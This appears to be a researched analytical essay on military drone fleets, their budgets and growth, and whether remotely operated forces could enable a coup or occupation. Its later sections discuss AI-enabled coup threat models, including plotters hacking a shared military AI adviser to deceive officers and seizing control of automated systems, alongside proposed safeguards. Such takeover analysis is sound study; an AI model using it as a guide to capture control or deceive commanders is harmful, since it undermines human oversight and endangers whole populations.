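Ukraine has a central drone system, Mission Control, but it manages information. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Mykhailo Fedorov signs order to launch Mission Control* explains that each crew enters its drone type, launch point, route and mission, and commanders can then see what every crew is doing. By March 2026 all of Ukraine's corps used the system, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine has deployed unified drone management system in two months* (2026).

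Every level from a battalion to the General Staff and the ministry receives the same data, according to UNN's *In two months the Defense Forces deployed a unified drone control system*. None of these descriptions mentions a way for headquarters to fly a drone itself. A general who wants a strike still has to order a crew to carry it out.

The system could still make it harder for a crew to refuse. A commander who sees every mission as it happens can quickly notice that a crew has stopped flying and give the task to another crew. But the commander couldn't tell from a dashboard whether the first crew's excuse was genuine.

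### Standard controllers and common software

Ukraine's plan to replace several ground stations with a single one is the strongest evidence that control systems are becoming more alike. In April 2026 Fedorov said that the ministry had agreed common requirements for analogue fibre-optic drones, the most widespread kind, and was sending a prototype to units for combat testing. A digital version was to come next.

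A standard station would mostly help the crew beside it by giving them less to carry. But it would also make central control easier to build, because engineers would have to connect one kind of station to a network instead of dozens.

Remote piloting equipment may spread in a similar way. Wild Hornets' video and control equipment can go on any drone, according to dev.ua, and more than 100 Ukrainian units already use the company's drones. Ukraine has also cleared its first remote control system for operational use, including from abroad, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine approves first NATO-standard drone control system* (2026). "NATO-standard" here means that the system is codified, or listed in a shared supply catalogue, not that it can fly other NATO members' drones.

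Common autonomy software could extend central control further than a common controller could. A centre could send every drone the same order, such as a set of coordinates and a description of the target, and the software on each drone would work out how to fly there. Manufacturers would only have to agree on the format of the order, and could keep their own motors, cameras and airframes. There appears to be no public count of drones that share such software, so it is hard to say how widespread it is.

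A few large manufacturers could also create a common system without an official standard. TAF Industries, a Ukrainian company, told Ukrainska Pravda that it could expand to 100,000 drones a month, about 12% of Ukraine's current production. If all of these drones used the same software, one set of commands would work on more than a million drones a year. But most would still be controlled by short-range radio or cable, so a distant centre could reach them only through equipment that a crew had set up nearby.

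## How fast is the remotely operable share growing?

In 2000 the US Congress set a goal for a third of the armed forces' deep-strike aircraft, which bomb targets far inside defended territory, to be uncrewed by 2010. It set the same goal for ground combat vehicles by 2015. The armed forces missed both goals. They had no uncrewed deep-strike aircraft in service in 2010, and their ground robots in 2015 were mostly small machines for bomb disposal.

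The Senate Armed Services Committee (2000) had proposed the goals and added $246.3 million to speed up the technology, about 0.6% of the $39.31 billion it authorised for military research that year. Gertler points out that the Pentagon was starting with no uncrewed deep-strike aircraft. The main candidate, the Joint Unmanned Combat Air System, began as a fairly modest design but grew into a large, long-range aircraft with a heavy payload. Its cost rose, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 2006. The Army's robot vehicles were part of Future Combat Systems, a plan for networked vehicles and drones. The plan ran late, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 2009.

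The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan also created demand for a different kind of drone, one that could watch people hiding among civilians and strike quickly where the enemy had few air defences. The Pentagon's drone inventory grew from 167 in 2002 to nearly 7,500 in 2010, doubling about every 18 months, but most were hand-launched Ravens. If Congress had asked for a third of all aircraft to be uncrewed, the Pentagon would have met the goal without building any uncrewed bombers.

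Later plans for large drones were also too optimistic. In 2011 the Pentagon expected its fleet of Predators, Reapers, Global Hawks and similar aircraft to grow from about 340 in 2012 to about 650 in 2021. The fleet probably never got that large. The Air Force's armed drone fleet has shrunk by more than a third since around 2010, from 215 Predators and Reapers to 135 Reapers in May 2026.

However, the fleet can carry more weapons than before. A Predator carried two Hellfire missiles, and a Reaper can now carry eight. At today's loads, the fleet's capacity rose from about 750 missiles to 1,080.

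Congress set a stronger rule in a fiscal 2007 law, which required the Pentagon to prefer uncrewed systems. Anyone who wanted to develop a crewed system had to certify that an uncrewed one couldn't do the job. The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request still includes $5.04 billion for the F-47, a new crewed fighter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). That is about twice the $2.58 billion for collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), the partly autonomous jets meant to fly beside it.

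The Pentagon's Replicator programme, announced in 2023, had similar trouble. It was supposed to field large numbers of cheap drones to counter China, but Defense One reports that by 2025 it had stalled, with no permanent place in the Pentagon and no steady funding. The Pentagon dissolved it late that year and moved its work to a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

### What the $53.6 billion would buy

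The Pentagon asked for $53.6 billion for drones in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Less than a third of that would buy the drones themselves. The breakdown below comes from the Pentagon's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026).

| Purpose | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles | 16.85 | 31% |
| Defence against enemy drones | 14.40 | 27% |
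| Supplying uncrewed systems in a war zone | 13.53 | 25% |
| Software that lets them work together | 4.50 | 8% |
| Personnel, training and exercises | 4.32 | 8% |

The 27% for defence against drones wouldn't raise the remotely operable share much, because most of it would go to protecting more than 250 sites. The 8% for software could have a disproportionately large effect, because shared software would make central control easier. It includes common interfaces, mission control and "intent-based tasking", in which a commander states a goal and the machines work out how to reach it.

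The overview doesn't give the number of drones the $16.85 billion would buy, and refers readers to classified documents. The number depends almost entirely on the type of drone. The money would buy about 8.4 million small drones at $2,000 each, the Army's price limit for its own FPV model, or about 840 CCAs at the Air Force's target price of $20 million each. The Pentagon says the money is for buying small drones in mass, including one-way attack drones, so the true number is probably closer to 8.4 million.

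The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is about four times what it requested for all autonomous systems the year before. The 2027 request is $54.6 billion, including $1 billion from the regular budget, and the earlier request was $13.4 billion (DefenseScoop, 2026). Headlines exaggerated the increase. Breaking Defense (2026) reported a rise of 24,070%, measured from the $225.9 million the group received in fiscal 2026. The $13.4 billion is a fairer starting point because the other $53.6 billion in the 2027 request covers all the department's uncrewed efforts, including training and maintenance, a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose.

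### What Congress has approved

Congress had approved none of the $53.6 billion by late November 2026. The Pentagon had put the money in a $350 billion package that depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures with a simple majority. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a package of that size was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Beinart's *Coons* (2026) reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel thought Congress had run out of time for it.

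The regular spending bill for fiscal 2027 wasn't settled either. The Senate's version has $6.2 billion for drones and defence against them, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. This includes an extra $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, about 6% of what the Pentagon wanted for it. The $6.2 billion excludes large drones such as CCAs, which have separate budget lines.

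Even approved money can take a long time to turn into drones. Congress gave the Pentagon about $152 billion through reconciliation in 2025. Almost a year later, the Pentagon had committed only half of it to contracts or other spending, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The committee argues that manufacturers invest in new factories when they expect steady yearly orders, which a single large payment doesn't provide. The committee was defending its own control over the yearly budget, but Replicator's history supports the argument.

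### Why 8% and 3% aren't one series

Drones received about 8% of the money for buying US military aircraft in fiscal 2011. In fiscal 2027, Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), a type of drone, account for $996.5 million of the Air Force's $30.64 billion aircraft request, or about 3%, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*. These figures don't show whether drones' share has grown or fallen, because the 2027 figure covers only one type of drone and only the Air Force.

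The 8% covers medium and large drones bought by all the services, while the 3% covers only one type of drone bought by one service. The 3% figure leaves out the Navy's drones. The Air Force no longer buys the Reaper, which made up much of its drone spending in 2011. The Army has traditionally paid for its drones from an account called "Other Procurement", so a percentage based on aircraft accounts can miss them too.

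| Fiscal year | Drone money counted | Total it is compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | purchases of medium and large drones, all services | purchases of all military aircraft | 8% |
| 2027 (request) | purchases of CCAs | Air Force aircraft purchases | 3% |
| 2027 (request) | purchases and development of large drones, all services | purchases and development of the main aircraft programmes | 8% |
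| 2027 (request) | large drones plus the $16.85 billion | purchases and development of all weapons and equipment | 3% |

The third row comes from adding up the Congressional Research Service's figures for five drone programmes, which total $5.8 billion out of $73.6 billion in aircraft funding. It is the closest match to the 2011 figure, although it includes development costs. By that comparison, drones' share of aircraft funding has hardly changed in 16 years. The Pentagon requested $3.9 billion to buy and develop drones for fiscal 2012, and the increase to $5.8 billion is about the same as inflation.

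Even if Congress approved all of the one-time fund, uncrewed systems would receive only about 3% of the $757 billion requested for buying and developing weapons and equipment (fourth row). This figure leaves out the Army's smaller programmes, which are too small to raise it much. Tracking only aircraft accounts can miss drone spending. The Pentagon put the drone fund in its research budget, so it could spend $16.85 billion on drones without changing the 3% in the second row.

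### Targets, contracts and deliveries

Military planners announce far more drones than they order, and they order more than they receive. The table lists announced, ordered and received drones separately for the main published plans.

| Plan | Target | Date | Ordered or requested | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force CCAs | at least 500 | 2032 | money requested for about 40 | prototypes |
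| US Air Force Reaper successors | at least 180, or 500 | fielding at scale in about three years | bids invited in July 2026 | none |
| US Army aircraft | about 90% uncrewed | "next several years" | mostly small drones | no total |
| British Army weapons | 20% crewed, 40% reusable, 40% expendable | no clear date | no total | no total |
| US Navy large uncrewed vessels | about 150 | 2045 | one medium vessel in the one-time request for 2027 | a few test vessels |
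| Ukrainian ground robots | more than 25,000 | no clear date | 25,000 by late April 2026 | "thousands" by then |
| Russian FPV drones | over 7 million | 2026 | no figure | no figure |
| Chinese uncrewed forces | no published target | none | no figure | no figure |

The Air Force's target for collaborative combat aircraft has risen quickly. In 2024 it planned to have more than 100 delivered or on order by 2029. By May 2026 it was aiming for more than 150 by the end of its five-year plan (Air Force Times). That September the target rose to at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). The Air Force has picked two manufacturers, Anduril and General Atomics, but no production aircraft seem to have reached a combat squadron.

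Air & Space Forces Magazine estimates that the 2027 request would pay for around 40 CCAs at just under $25 million each. The Air Force would then have to buy about 90 a year over the next five years to reach 500. That rate is possible, since the Pentagon's 2027 request includes 85 F-35 fighters, which are much more expensive. But the first 40 CCAs still need Congress's approval, and most of the 500 depend on budgets the Pentagon hasn't written yet.

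The plan to replace the Reaper is less advanced. The new drone, the Massed Modular Aircraft, should cost about $10 million before sensors and weapons, compared with $30–50 million for a Reaper. In its first notice to manufacturers, the Pentagon asked for 20 drones ready for use by fiscal 2031, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper*. After the losses over Iran, officials moved the schedule up to a prototype within a year and fielding "at scale within three years", according to Breaking Defense's *After ‘concerning’ losses, Air Force pushes to replace Reaper faster*.

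Lieutenant General Christopher Niemi, the Air Force's chief modernisation officer, told reporters that the Air Force would probably field "at least 180". Trevithick reports that the service wants 500, so 180 may be the minimum and 500 the number it hopes for. Niemi also said, "I can't buy an MMA today," and added that the Air Force couldn't simply buy 100 of the newer Reaper model this year instead.

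If the Air Force reached 500 of each type by 2032 and kept all its crewed aircraft, large drones would make up about 18% of its fleet, up from about 3% now, and about 7% of all US military aircraft. Reaching that share in six years would require two programmes to deliver on time, and the Pentagon's record of doing so since 2000 is poor.

### How the Army could meet its target with unarmed drones

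To become about 90% uncrewed, as General James Rainey hopes, the Army would need nearly 40,000 drones beside its roughly 4,400 crewed aircraft.

The Army wants 5,880 short-range reconnaissance systems over five years, each with two small drones, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Unmanned Systems is America’s Military Buying in 2026?*. Those 11,760 aircraft would raise the uncrewed share from 10% to about 74% without adding any weapons.

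The Army's fleet of larger drones, by contrast, is shrinking. The Army retired the last of its Shadow reconnaissance drones in 2024 without a replacement, and the Pentagon then cancelled the programme meant to provide one. The Pentagon also cancelled further purchases of the armed Gray Eagle in 2025, on the grounds that large drones and helicopters had survived poorly over Ukraine. The Army plans to retire its older Gray Eagles by 2028. Some members of Congress want to keep buying them, and the House spending bill for 2027 includes $300 million for the aircraft, five times the Pentagon's request.

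On the ground, the Army may order up to 2,195 robots, but these carry equipment for infantry and don't count as remotely operable force.

### Britain and the US Navy

Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 proposes a 20-40-40 mix for the army: 20% crewed platforms such as tanks and helicopters, 40% reusable drones, and 40% "consumable" weapons, which are used only once. The consumables include shells and missiles as well as one-way drones, so this is not a plan for an 80% uncrewed army. Any army that fires large numbers of shells already has a large consumable share. The review doesn't make clear whether the percentages refer to money, numbers or effect on the enemy.

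In 2022, the US Navy planned to have about 150 large uncrewed surface vessels and submarines by 2045, alongside more than 350 crewed ships. About 30% of its hulls would then be uncrewed, but a far smaller share of its tonnage. The one-time part of the 2027 request includes $7.65 billion for ships and shipyards, of which $50 million is for one medium uncrewed vessel, though the drone fund could pay for more. The Navy also wants three MQ-25 Stingrays for 2027, for $1.75 billion including development. These are large drones meant mainly to refuel crewed fighters.

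### Converting crewed machines

A government could also raise the share by converting aircraft and vehicles it already has, as engineers have done for decades. The US Air Force turns retired F-16s into QF-16s, which serve as targets in missile tests and first flew with an empty cockpit in 2013. Conversion has cost roughly $1–2 million per aircraft, perhaps a tenth of the target price of a new CCA.

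Controllers fly the QF-16 as a target over test ranges that have the right radio equipment. It is still far from being a remotely operated fighter. A combat version would need a long-range link that resists jamming, sensors that let a distant operator understand a fight, and a way to release weapons safely. Software has flown a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, but with safety pilots in the cockpit.

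China has gone further towards combat use. In September 2025 it displayed an uncrewed version of the J-6, a fighter based on a 1950s Soviet design. Outside estimates put the number converted in the low hundreds. The converted jets would most likely serve as decoys or one-way attack aircraft, roles that place much lower demands on the control link than dogfighting does.

Converted helicopters have mostly carried cargo. A Black Hawk flew without anyone on board in 2022. In 2025 its manufacturer, Sikorsky, showed a version with the cockpit removed to make room for cargo. The conversion took about ten months. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that the US Army is interested in turning retired Black Hawks into uncrewed supply aircraft.

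The US Navy has tested converting crewed ships to automatic control. In 2020 the Ranger, a former supply vessel for offshore oil rigs, sailed about 4,700 nautical miles to California. It was under automatic control for almost all of the trip, with some people aboard. The next year it fired a large missile from a launcher on its deck. Russia has used a cruder method on land, packing old tanks with explosives and sending them towards Ukrainian positions without a crew.

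These examples show that removing the driver or pilot is possible at modest cost, but there is much less evidence that anyone can do it quickly for a whole fleet. If the United States converted 25 retired aircraft a year, roughly the pace of the QF-16 programme, it would have 250 after ten years, or about 2% of its military fleet. A wartime programme could go faster, but each aircraft would still need mechanics, fuel and a runway.

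Converting an aircraft that is still in service raises the remotely operable share slightly more than buying a drone does, because it also reduces the crewed fleet. Suppose a force has 99 crewed aircraft and one drone. To reach 10%, it would have to buy ten more drones or convert nine of its crewed aircraft. The difference is larger at higher shares. To reach 50%, the same force would have to buy 98 drones or convert 49 aircraft.

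### The growth arithmetic

If the crewed fleet stays the same size, the number of drones has to grow elevenfold for the uncrewed share to rise from 1% to 10%. At 1%, there is one drone for every 99 crewed aircraft, and at 10% there are 11. This growth takes ln 11 / ln g years, where g is the yearly growth factor. If the number of drones grows 10% a year (g = 1.1), it takes about 25 years.

| Growth of the drone fleet | From 1% to 10% | From 3% to 10% | From 1% to 50% |
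|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 25 years | 13 years | 48 years |
| 25% a year | 11 years | 6 years | 21 years |
| Doubling every two years (41% a year) | 7 years | 4 years | 13 years |

The starting share matters a lot when growth is slow. The 3% column fits large drones of all kinds. For armed aircraft alone, a starting share closer to 1% fits better, and the wait at 10% growth is then almost twice as long.

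The 10% rate is close to the best available forecast. Berenson and colleagues expect the number of large drones in the countries they cover to grow by about 10% a year until 2036, and the whole military fleet to grow from 44,700 aircraft to 50,700. If there were 1,400 large drones at the start of 2025, there would be about 4,000 by 2036, or 8% of the total. About 2,500 of the 6,000 additional aircraft would be drones, so most would be crewed. The forecast comes from a consultancy that advises on this market, and it predates the Air Force's target of 500 CCAs.

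No large armed drone fleet is known to have kept doubling every two years for long, but growing that fast wouldn't necessarily be expensive. The United States has about 13,000 crewed military aircraft, so raising the remotely operable share from 1% to 10% would take about 1,300 more large drones. At $20 million each, they would cost about $26 billion, less than the Air Force's aircraft request for a single year. Weapons, bases, crews and replacements for losses would add to that. Still, the time needed to design the drones, build factories and persuade Congress to pay every year is a bigger obstacle than the price of the aircraft.

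The number of small drones has grown much faster, but their growth rates can't be used directly in the table. The Pentagon's inventory grew fast in the 2000s but was mostly unarmed. Ukraine's deliveries more than doubled between 2025 and 2026, but that figure counts drones supplied rather than drones in service.

### Losses

A drone fleet grows by the number of drones bought minus the number lost or retired. If a force loses 25% of its drones in a year, it has to buy 25% of its original number to stay the same size and 35% to grow by a tenth. The Reaper losses of 2026 therefore reduced the share of drones in the US fleet, because no production line was open to replace them.

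Losses also limit the size of a drone fleet. If a force buys the same number of drones every year and loses a fixed percentage of its fleet, the fleet stops growing when annual losses equal annual purchases.

| Drones bought per year | Ceiling if 10% are lost or retired each year | Ceiling if 25% are |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 200 |
| 90 | 900 | 360 |

By buying 90 CCAs a year, the Air Force could reach its target of 500 in peacetime, but not in a long war with losses like the Reaper's. In such a war, it would need to buy 125 a year just to keep 500, at a cost of about $2.5 billion a year.

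Cheap drones make this harder to avoid, because their designers accept higher losses in return for a lower price. The drones may also wear out sooner. DefenseScoop reports that the Air Force is considering a shorter service life for the Reaper's successor, which would save money on major overhauls. If each aircraft lasted ten years, the Air Force would have to retire about a tenth of the fleet every year, even if none were shot down.

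### Slow retirement of crewed aircraft

Retiring crewed aircraft also raises the uncrewed share, but slowly. Halving the crewed fleet would raise a 1% share to only about 2%. If the number of drones grows by 10% a year and the crewed fleet shrinks by 2% a year, the share takes 21 years to go from 1% to 10%. If the crewed fleet shrinks by 5% a year, it takes 16 years. If drones double every two years, shrinking the crewed fleet by 5% a year shortens that time only from seven years to six.

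The American fleet has been shrinking much more slowly than in these examples. FlightGlobal's total for the United States fell by about 0.3% a year between its 2020 and 2026 editions. Military aircraft can serve for decades, and the Pentagon still pays to modernise the B-52, a bomber last built in 1962.

Congress often further slows the retirement of crewed equipment. For 2027 the Pentagon proposed to buy one Black Hawk helicopter and five Chinooks. The House voted to authorise seven Black Hawks and 12 Chinooks, and its spending committee proposed $690 million for the Black Hawk, about ten times the Pentagon's request. A helicopter bought in 2027 could still be flying with a crew in the 2050s.

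## How large a share would be enough to seize or hold power?

The share an attacker would need depends on the task. A few armed drones can kill a leader. Some coups took a capital with fewer than 200 soldiers. Controlling a large, hostile city for months has usually required tens of thousands of people.

### Killing or disabling leaders

Remotely operated weapons can already kill leaders. In January 2020 an American Reaper killed Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most prominent general, near Baghdad's airport. In November 2021 attackers flew small explosive drones at the home of Iraq's prime minister, who survived. A force that could do this would be too small to noticeably change any of the percentages for aircraft or personnel.

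Killing a leader doesn't give the killer the leader's power, though. Iran named Soleimani's successor within a day of his killing. The United States has 18 officials in line to replace a president, and the armed forces would presumably obey whichever of them took over.

In February 1981, about 200 Civil Guards stormed the lower house of Spain's parliament and held its members and the cabinet hostage overnight, while a general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. The plotters had captured nearly everyone who ran the country, but not King Juan Carlos, the one person who could tell the army what to expect. He telephoned the regional commanders and then went on television in uniform to say that he opposed the coup. The plotters surrendered the next day.

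### Coups by a few soldiers

To seize a capital, an attacker must get the rest of the state to accept a new government, at least for a few days. Forethought argues that this wouldn't require a fully automated military, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene. A footnote gives three examples from a 2020 book by the political scientist Erica De Bruin.

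| Coup | Soldiers who carried it out | Size of the army | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabon, February 1964 | 150 | about 600 | French troops restored the president within two days |
| Dahomey (now Benin), December 1967 | 60 | about 1,500 | the leader gave up the presidency after two days and became prime minister |
| Ghana, December 1981 | 10 | several thousand | Jerry Rawlings ruled until 2001 |

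None of these forces was as large as a battalion, which usually has 300 to 1,000 soldiers. The examples therefore suggest that even less than a battalion can be enough for a coup, but they are much weaker evidence that such a small group can stay in power.

The Gabonese coup took place in February 1964 and failed after about two days, though the footnote dates it to 1963 and calls it successful. The plotters took the palace, the radio station and the post office without firing a shot, and Gabon's senior officers stayed at home. But more than 600 French paratroopers then landed at the airport, which the plotters had closed but not blocked. The 150 included some police and gendarmes, so the soldiers among them were a little less than a quarter of the army.

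In Dahomey, Maurice Kouandété toppled the president with 60 soldiers, about 4% of the army. France refused to recognise him, and he handed the presidency to a more popular officer whom he had earlier put under house arrest. He overthrew another president in 1969, but the army wouldn't accept him as leader and he lost the office after three days. His third attempt, in 1972, failed.

Ghana is the best example for Forethought's argument, since Rawlings stayed in office for 19 years, the last eight as elected president. However, he had already led one coup in 1979, and many ordinary soldiers supported him, so he wasn't an outsider with ten men.

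### What soldiers expect of each other

Political scientist Naunihal Singh's *Seizing power* (2014) offers an explanation of how such small groups can win. Singh studied ten coups in Ghana in detail and treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each player wants to make the same choice as the others. Soldiers who back the losing side risk prison or death, and few want to fight their own colleagues, so most try to join whichever side they think will win. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes that soldiers on the ground can rarely tell whether a coup is succeeding.

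Suppose a country has 100 unit commanders who all dislike a coup, but each will resist only if they expect at least 30 others to. If they all expect ten commanders to resist, none will, but if they all expect 40 to, every one will, even though their loyalties and weapons are the same in both cases.

Plotters therefore try to make people expect the coup to succeed. They seize a radio station and announce that they have already won, or they take important buildings so that the announcement sounds true. In the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Davidson describes another tactic, in which plotters gather the senior commanders, tell them that everyone in the room supports the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. Each commander who stays silent makes the claim more believable to the others.

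Singh also compiled a list of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and found that plotters who could make success look inevitable were much more likely to succeed. Causation may partly run the other way, because a coup that is already winning will also look inevitable. But the theory explains why 60 soldiers could beat 1,500, which a count of weapons can't.

Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought paper, uses the theory to argue that a minority can be enough. He told Filan that a tenth of the military could take the main buildings, silence the key commanders and make it seem that everyone supported the new leader. In an automated force, he thinks 10% of the systems could be enough if the other 90% defaulted to doing nothing in a constitutional crisis. He concedes that a third of the military would lose to the other two-thirds if the larger group knew they agreed with each other.

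### An attacker with no soldiers

The small coups worked because other soldiers stood aside. Forethought lists possible reasons they did, including fear of bloodshed, pressure on key people, popular support, confusion and inertia. Several of these reasons would be weaker if the attacker had only machines.

Soldiers may hesitate to shoot at a neighbouring battalion because they trained with its members, but they can shoot down a drone without killing a colleague. The leader of an ordinary coup can also offer other officers a place in the new government, and they may know him well enough to believe him. An anonymous hacker can't easily make a credible offer. Officers might also expect a ruler with a robot army to dismiss them, which would give them a strong reason to fight.

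The crewed majority would also have many ways to respond. Soldiers could cut the power to a control centre, guard the depots where drones and warheads are stored, and retake buildings that the machines could not search or hold. Crews and maintainers could also refuse to prepare drones for flight.

Turkey's failed coup of July 2016 shows how a large modern army can defeat a rebel minority, even one with far more firepower than any of the three small coups had. The Turkish general staff said that about 8,600 soldiers, or 1.5% of the armed forces, took part with 35 aircraft and 37 helicopters. The rebels bombed the parliament building and forced a state television presenter to read their statement. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan then appeared on a private channel by video call and asked people to go into the streets.

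Loyal commanders spoke out against the coup, and police fought the plotters in Ankara and Istanbul. The authorities cut power to one air base the plotters had used, and loyal aircraft bombed the runway of another. The coup had largely collapsed by morning. The plotters had jets over the capital and thousands of people on the ground, so a force of only drones would probably have done worse against the same opposition.

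Turkey is an imperfect comparison, because some of the plotters' soldiers gave up when crowds surrounded them. A drone can't feel pity or fear, and its operator might be hundreds of kilometres away. But the resistance in Turkey began as soon as people heard that the president was alive and that parts of the army opposed the coup. An attacker would have to stop such news from spreading, whatever weapons he used.

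### Disabling or misleading the other forces

Forethought replies that an attacker with very powerful AI could keep the other forces from intervening. He could seize some systems and disable others, or break into military communications and make the coup look inevitable. In one of the paper's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. The plotters hack it and use it to tell every officer at once that the coup has broad support in the military. That would have the same effect as capturing a radio station, except that the message would come from a source each officer trusted.

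A cyberattack could ground aircraft or leave a warship without radar, but it would do little to an infantry company that has rifles, lorries and a commander who can give orders by voice. People and crewed vehicles still make up most of every large army, so an attacker who disabled every network would leave many soldiers able to fight, though the evidence for this is fairly weak.

Cutting communications has sometimes failed to stop resistance. In June 1966, paratroopers in the Republic of the Congo took part of the capital, Brazzaville, and cut its telephone and transport links. More than 200 Cuban soldiers stationed in the city protected the government and its radio station, and the coup failed after ten days. In the first hours of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems, including some that Ukrainian forces used, but Ukraine's army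 kept fighting.

Cutting communications can also help an attacker. Davidson's argument depends on loyal commanders not knowing that most of their colleagues agree with them, and commanders who can't talk to each other can't find out. But if the attacker cuts every link, his own announcement won't reach them either. He would need to block messages between loyal commanders while letting his own through. That is much harder than breaking a network, especially if officers can also use private phones, civilian television or a car.

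The second part, misleading the other forces, seems more plausible, but past attempts suggest it would be difficult. In March 2022 hackers used a Ukrainian news site to show a fake video of Zelensky telling soldiers to surrender. The fake was crude, and Zelensky denied it within minutes. In January 2019 a group of Gabonese soldiers announced on the radio that they had formed a "National Restoration Council", but loyal forces defeated them within hours.

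Better fakes would be harder to spot than the one of Zelensky, and AI systems could hold separate, convincing conversations with hundreds of commanders, which no plotter in the past could do. So these failures don't show that a well-prepared attacker would fail to deceive commanders. But the attacker has to keep enough of them fooled until they accept the new government, and any who can walk to the next barracks can check what they have heard. There also seems to be no public evidence that any army relies on a single AI adviser as much as the army in Forethought's scenario does.

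The rank of whoever controls the machines would matter too. Singh distinguishes coups that start among top officers from those that start in the middle ranks or among ordinary soldiers. A head of state who misuses machines already has the authority to call a meeting of generals and give orders that sound normal, while a hacker has to impersonate someone who does. The same number of drones is therefore probably more dangerous under a president who commands the armed forces than under an outsider.

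### Rival security forces

Many rulers protect themselves against coups by keeping armed forces outside the regular army, such as a presidential guard or a militarised police. Researchers call this counterbalancing. According to Hamilton College, where De Bruin teaches, these forces report to the government outside the military chain of command and have access to the places that coup plotters try to capture.

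De Bruin (2018) tested the method in *Preventing Coups d'état*, using 16 case studies and data on security forces in many countries. Coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who had rival forces. De Bruin found that rival forces work mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist a coup, rather than by making it harder for plotters to coordinate several organisations.

This difference matters for an attack by machines. If rival forces hinder coups mainly by making it hard to recruit and coordinate people, an attacker with enough obedient drones could avoid that difficulty. But if they work because some soldiers expect to be worse off after a coup and fight back, they could still help against drones, as long as those soldiers are human and can act without the network the attacker controls. This is an inference, because none of De Bruin's cases involved such an attacker.

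Rival forces would help less if they all used the same machines. Forethought warns that AI from one developer might design most military systems, in which case a few shared flaws could open most of them to an attacker. If a presidential guard and an army flew drones with the same software, for example, a hacker could use the same flaw against both.

Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several independent developers and that no one person control enough military AI systems to stage a coup. For example, each officer could command only a small group of machines, or large groups could act only on orders that several people had approved. Forethought also suggests remote off-switches that don't depend on the AI's judgement. More speculatively, it suggests forbidding autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so that human soldiers would have to deal with any rebellion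 at home.

The United States already divides its soldiers and police among many organisations, although mostly for reasons other than preventing a seizure of power. Its police belong to thousands of separate agencies, and state governors normally command the National Guard. Someone who took over the Pentagon's networks wouldn't automatically control either the police or the Guard.

Counterbalancing also has drawbacks. Hamilton College reports that De Bruin found no link between rival forces and fewer coup attempts. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), De Bruin argues that rival forces can anger the regular military enough to provoke new attempts and make a failed coup more likely to grow into a civil war. Splitting control of military AI might carry a similar risk, since two robot forces with different commanders could fight each other.

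### Controlling a population for months

The leaders of a successful coup may inherit a working state. If police officers, judges and tax collectors think the new government is there to stay, most of them will probably keep doing their jobs. The small group that seized power, like Rawlings's ten men in Ghana, then doesn't have to police the country itself and needs only enough force to deter open resistance.

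If many people refuse to accept the new rulers, the rulers need their own people in the streets. Military planners often use a ratio of 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants. RAND analyst James Quinlivan popularised this ratio in a 1995 article comparing past operations, including British campaigns in Malaya and Northern Ireland that reached about that level. The US Army and Marine Corps gave a similar figure in their 2006 manual on fighting insurgencies, but warned that the right number depended on the situation.

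Later research found little support for a fixed threshold. A 2011 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman looked at 171 campaigns against insurgents since the First World War. Governments with more troops per inhabitant did somewhat better, but success did not become likely at any ratio, including 20 per 1,000, and some governments won with far fewer troops. The ratio is only a rough guide, and because it comes from wars against armed rebels, it may be too high for a frightened city where few people fight back.

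For a city of 9 million, the ratio gives 180,000 people, while a few battalions would have perhaps 2,000. The table applies several other rates to a city of the same size.

| Force | Personnel per 1,000 inhabitants | Equivalent for a city of 9 million |
|---|---|---|
| A few battalions | 0.2 | 2,000 |
| American police, 2025 | 1.9 | 17,000 |
| Police in Xinjiang, 2017 | 4.8 | 43,000 |
| Planning ratio | 20 | 180,000 |
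| Troops sent to Beijing, 1989 | 17–28 | 150,000–250,000 |

The Beijing figure comes from estimates that China sent 180,000 to 300,000 soldiers to suppress the Tiananmen protests, in a city of nearly 11 million. The government may have sent more than it needed, partly so that no single unit could block the operation by refusing to take part. Even so, 2,000 people would be about a ninth of the number needed to match an ordinary American police rate, and more would be needed if people resisted.

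### How many people drones could replace

Drones could do much of the watching. Suppose the city covers 1,500 square kilometres and the government wants one small drone over each square kilometre at all times. If each flight lasts half an hour, that is 72,000 flights a day. With one pilot per drone and five people to fill each post around the clock, the government would need 7,500 pilots. If each pilot could handle five drones, it would need 1,500. Technicians would add to both figures, but the total would be small compared with 180,000.

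Arresting people, searching homes and running prisons would still take officers on the ground. Nobody knows what share of the work drones could take over. If drones did half of it, the government would need 90,000 people instead of 180,000. If they did nine-tenths, it would need 18,000, which is still nine times as many as a few battalions have.

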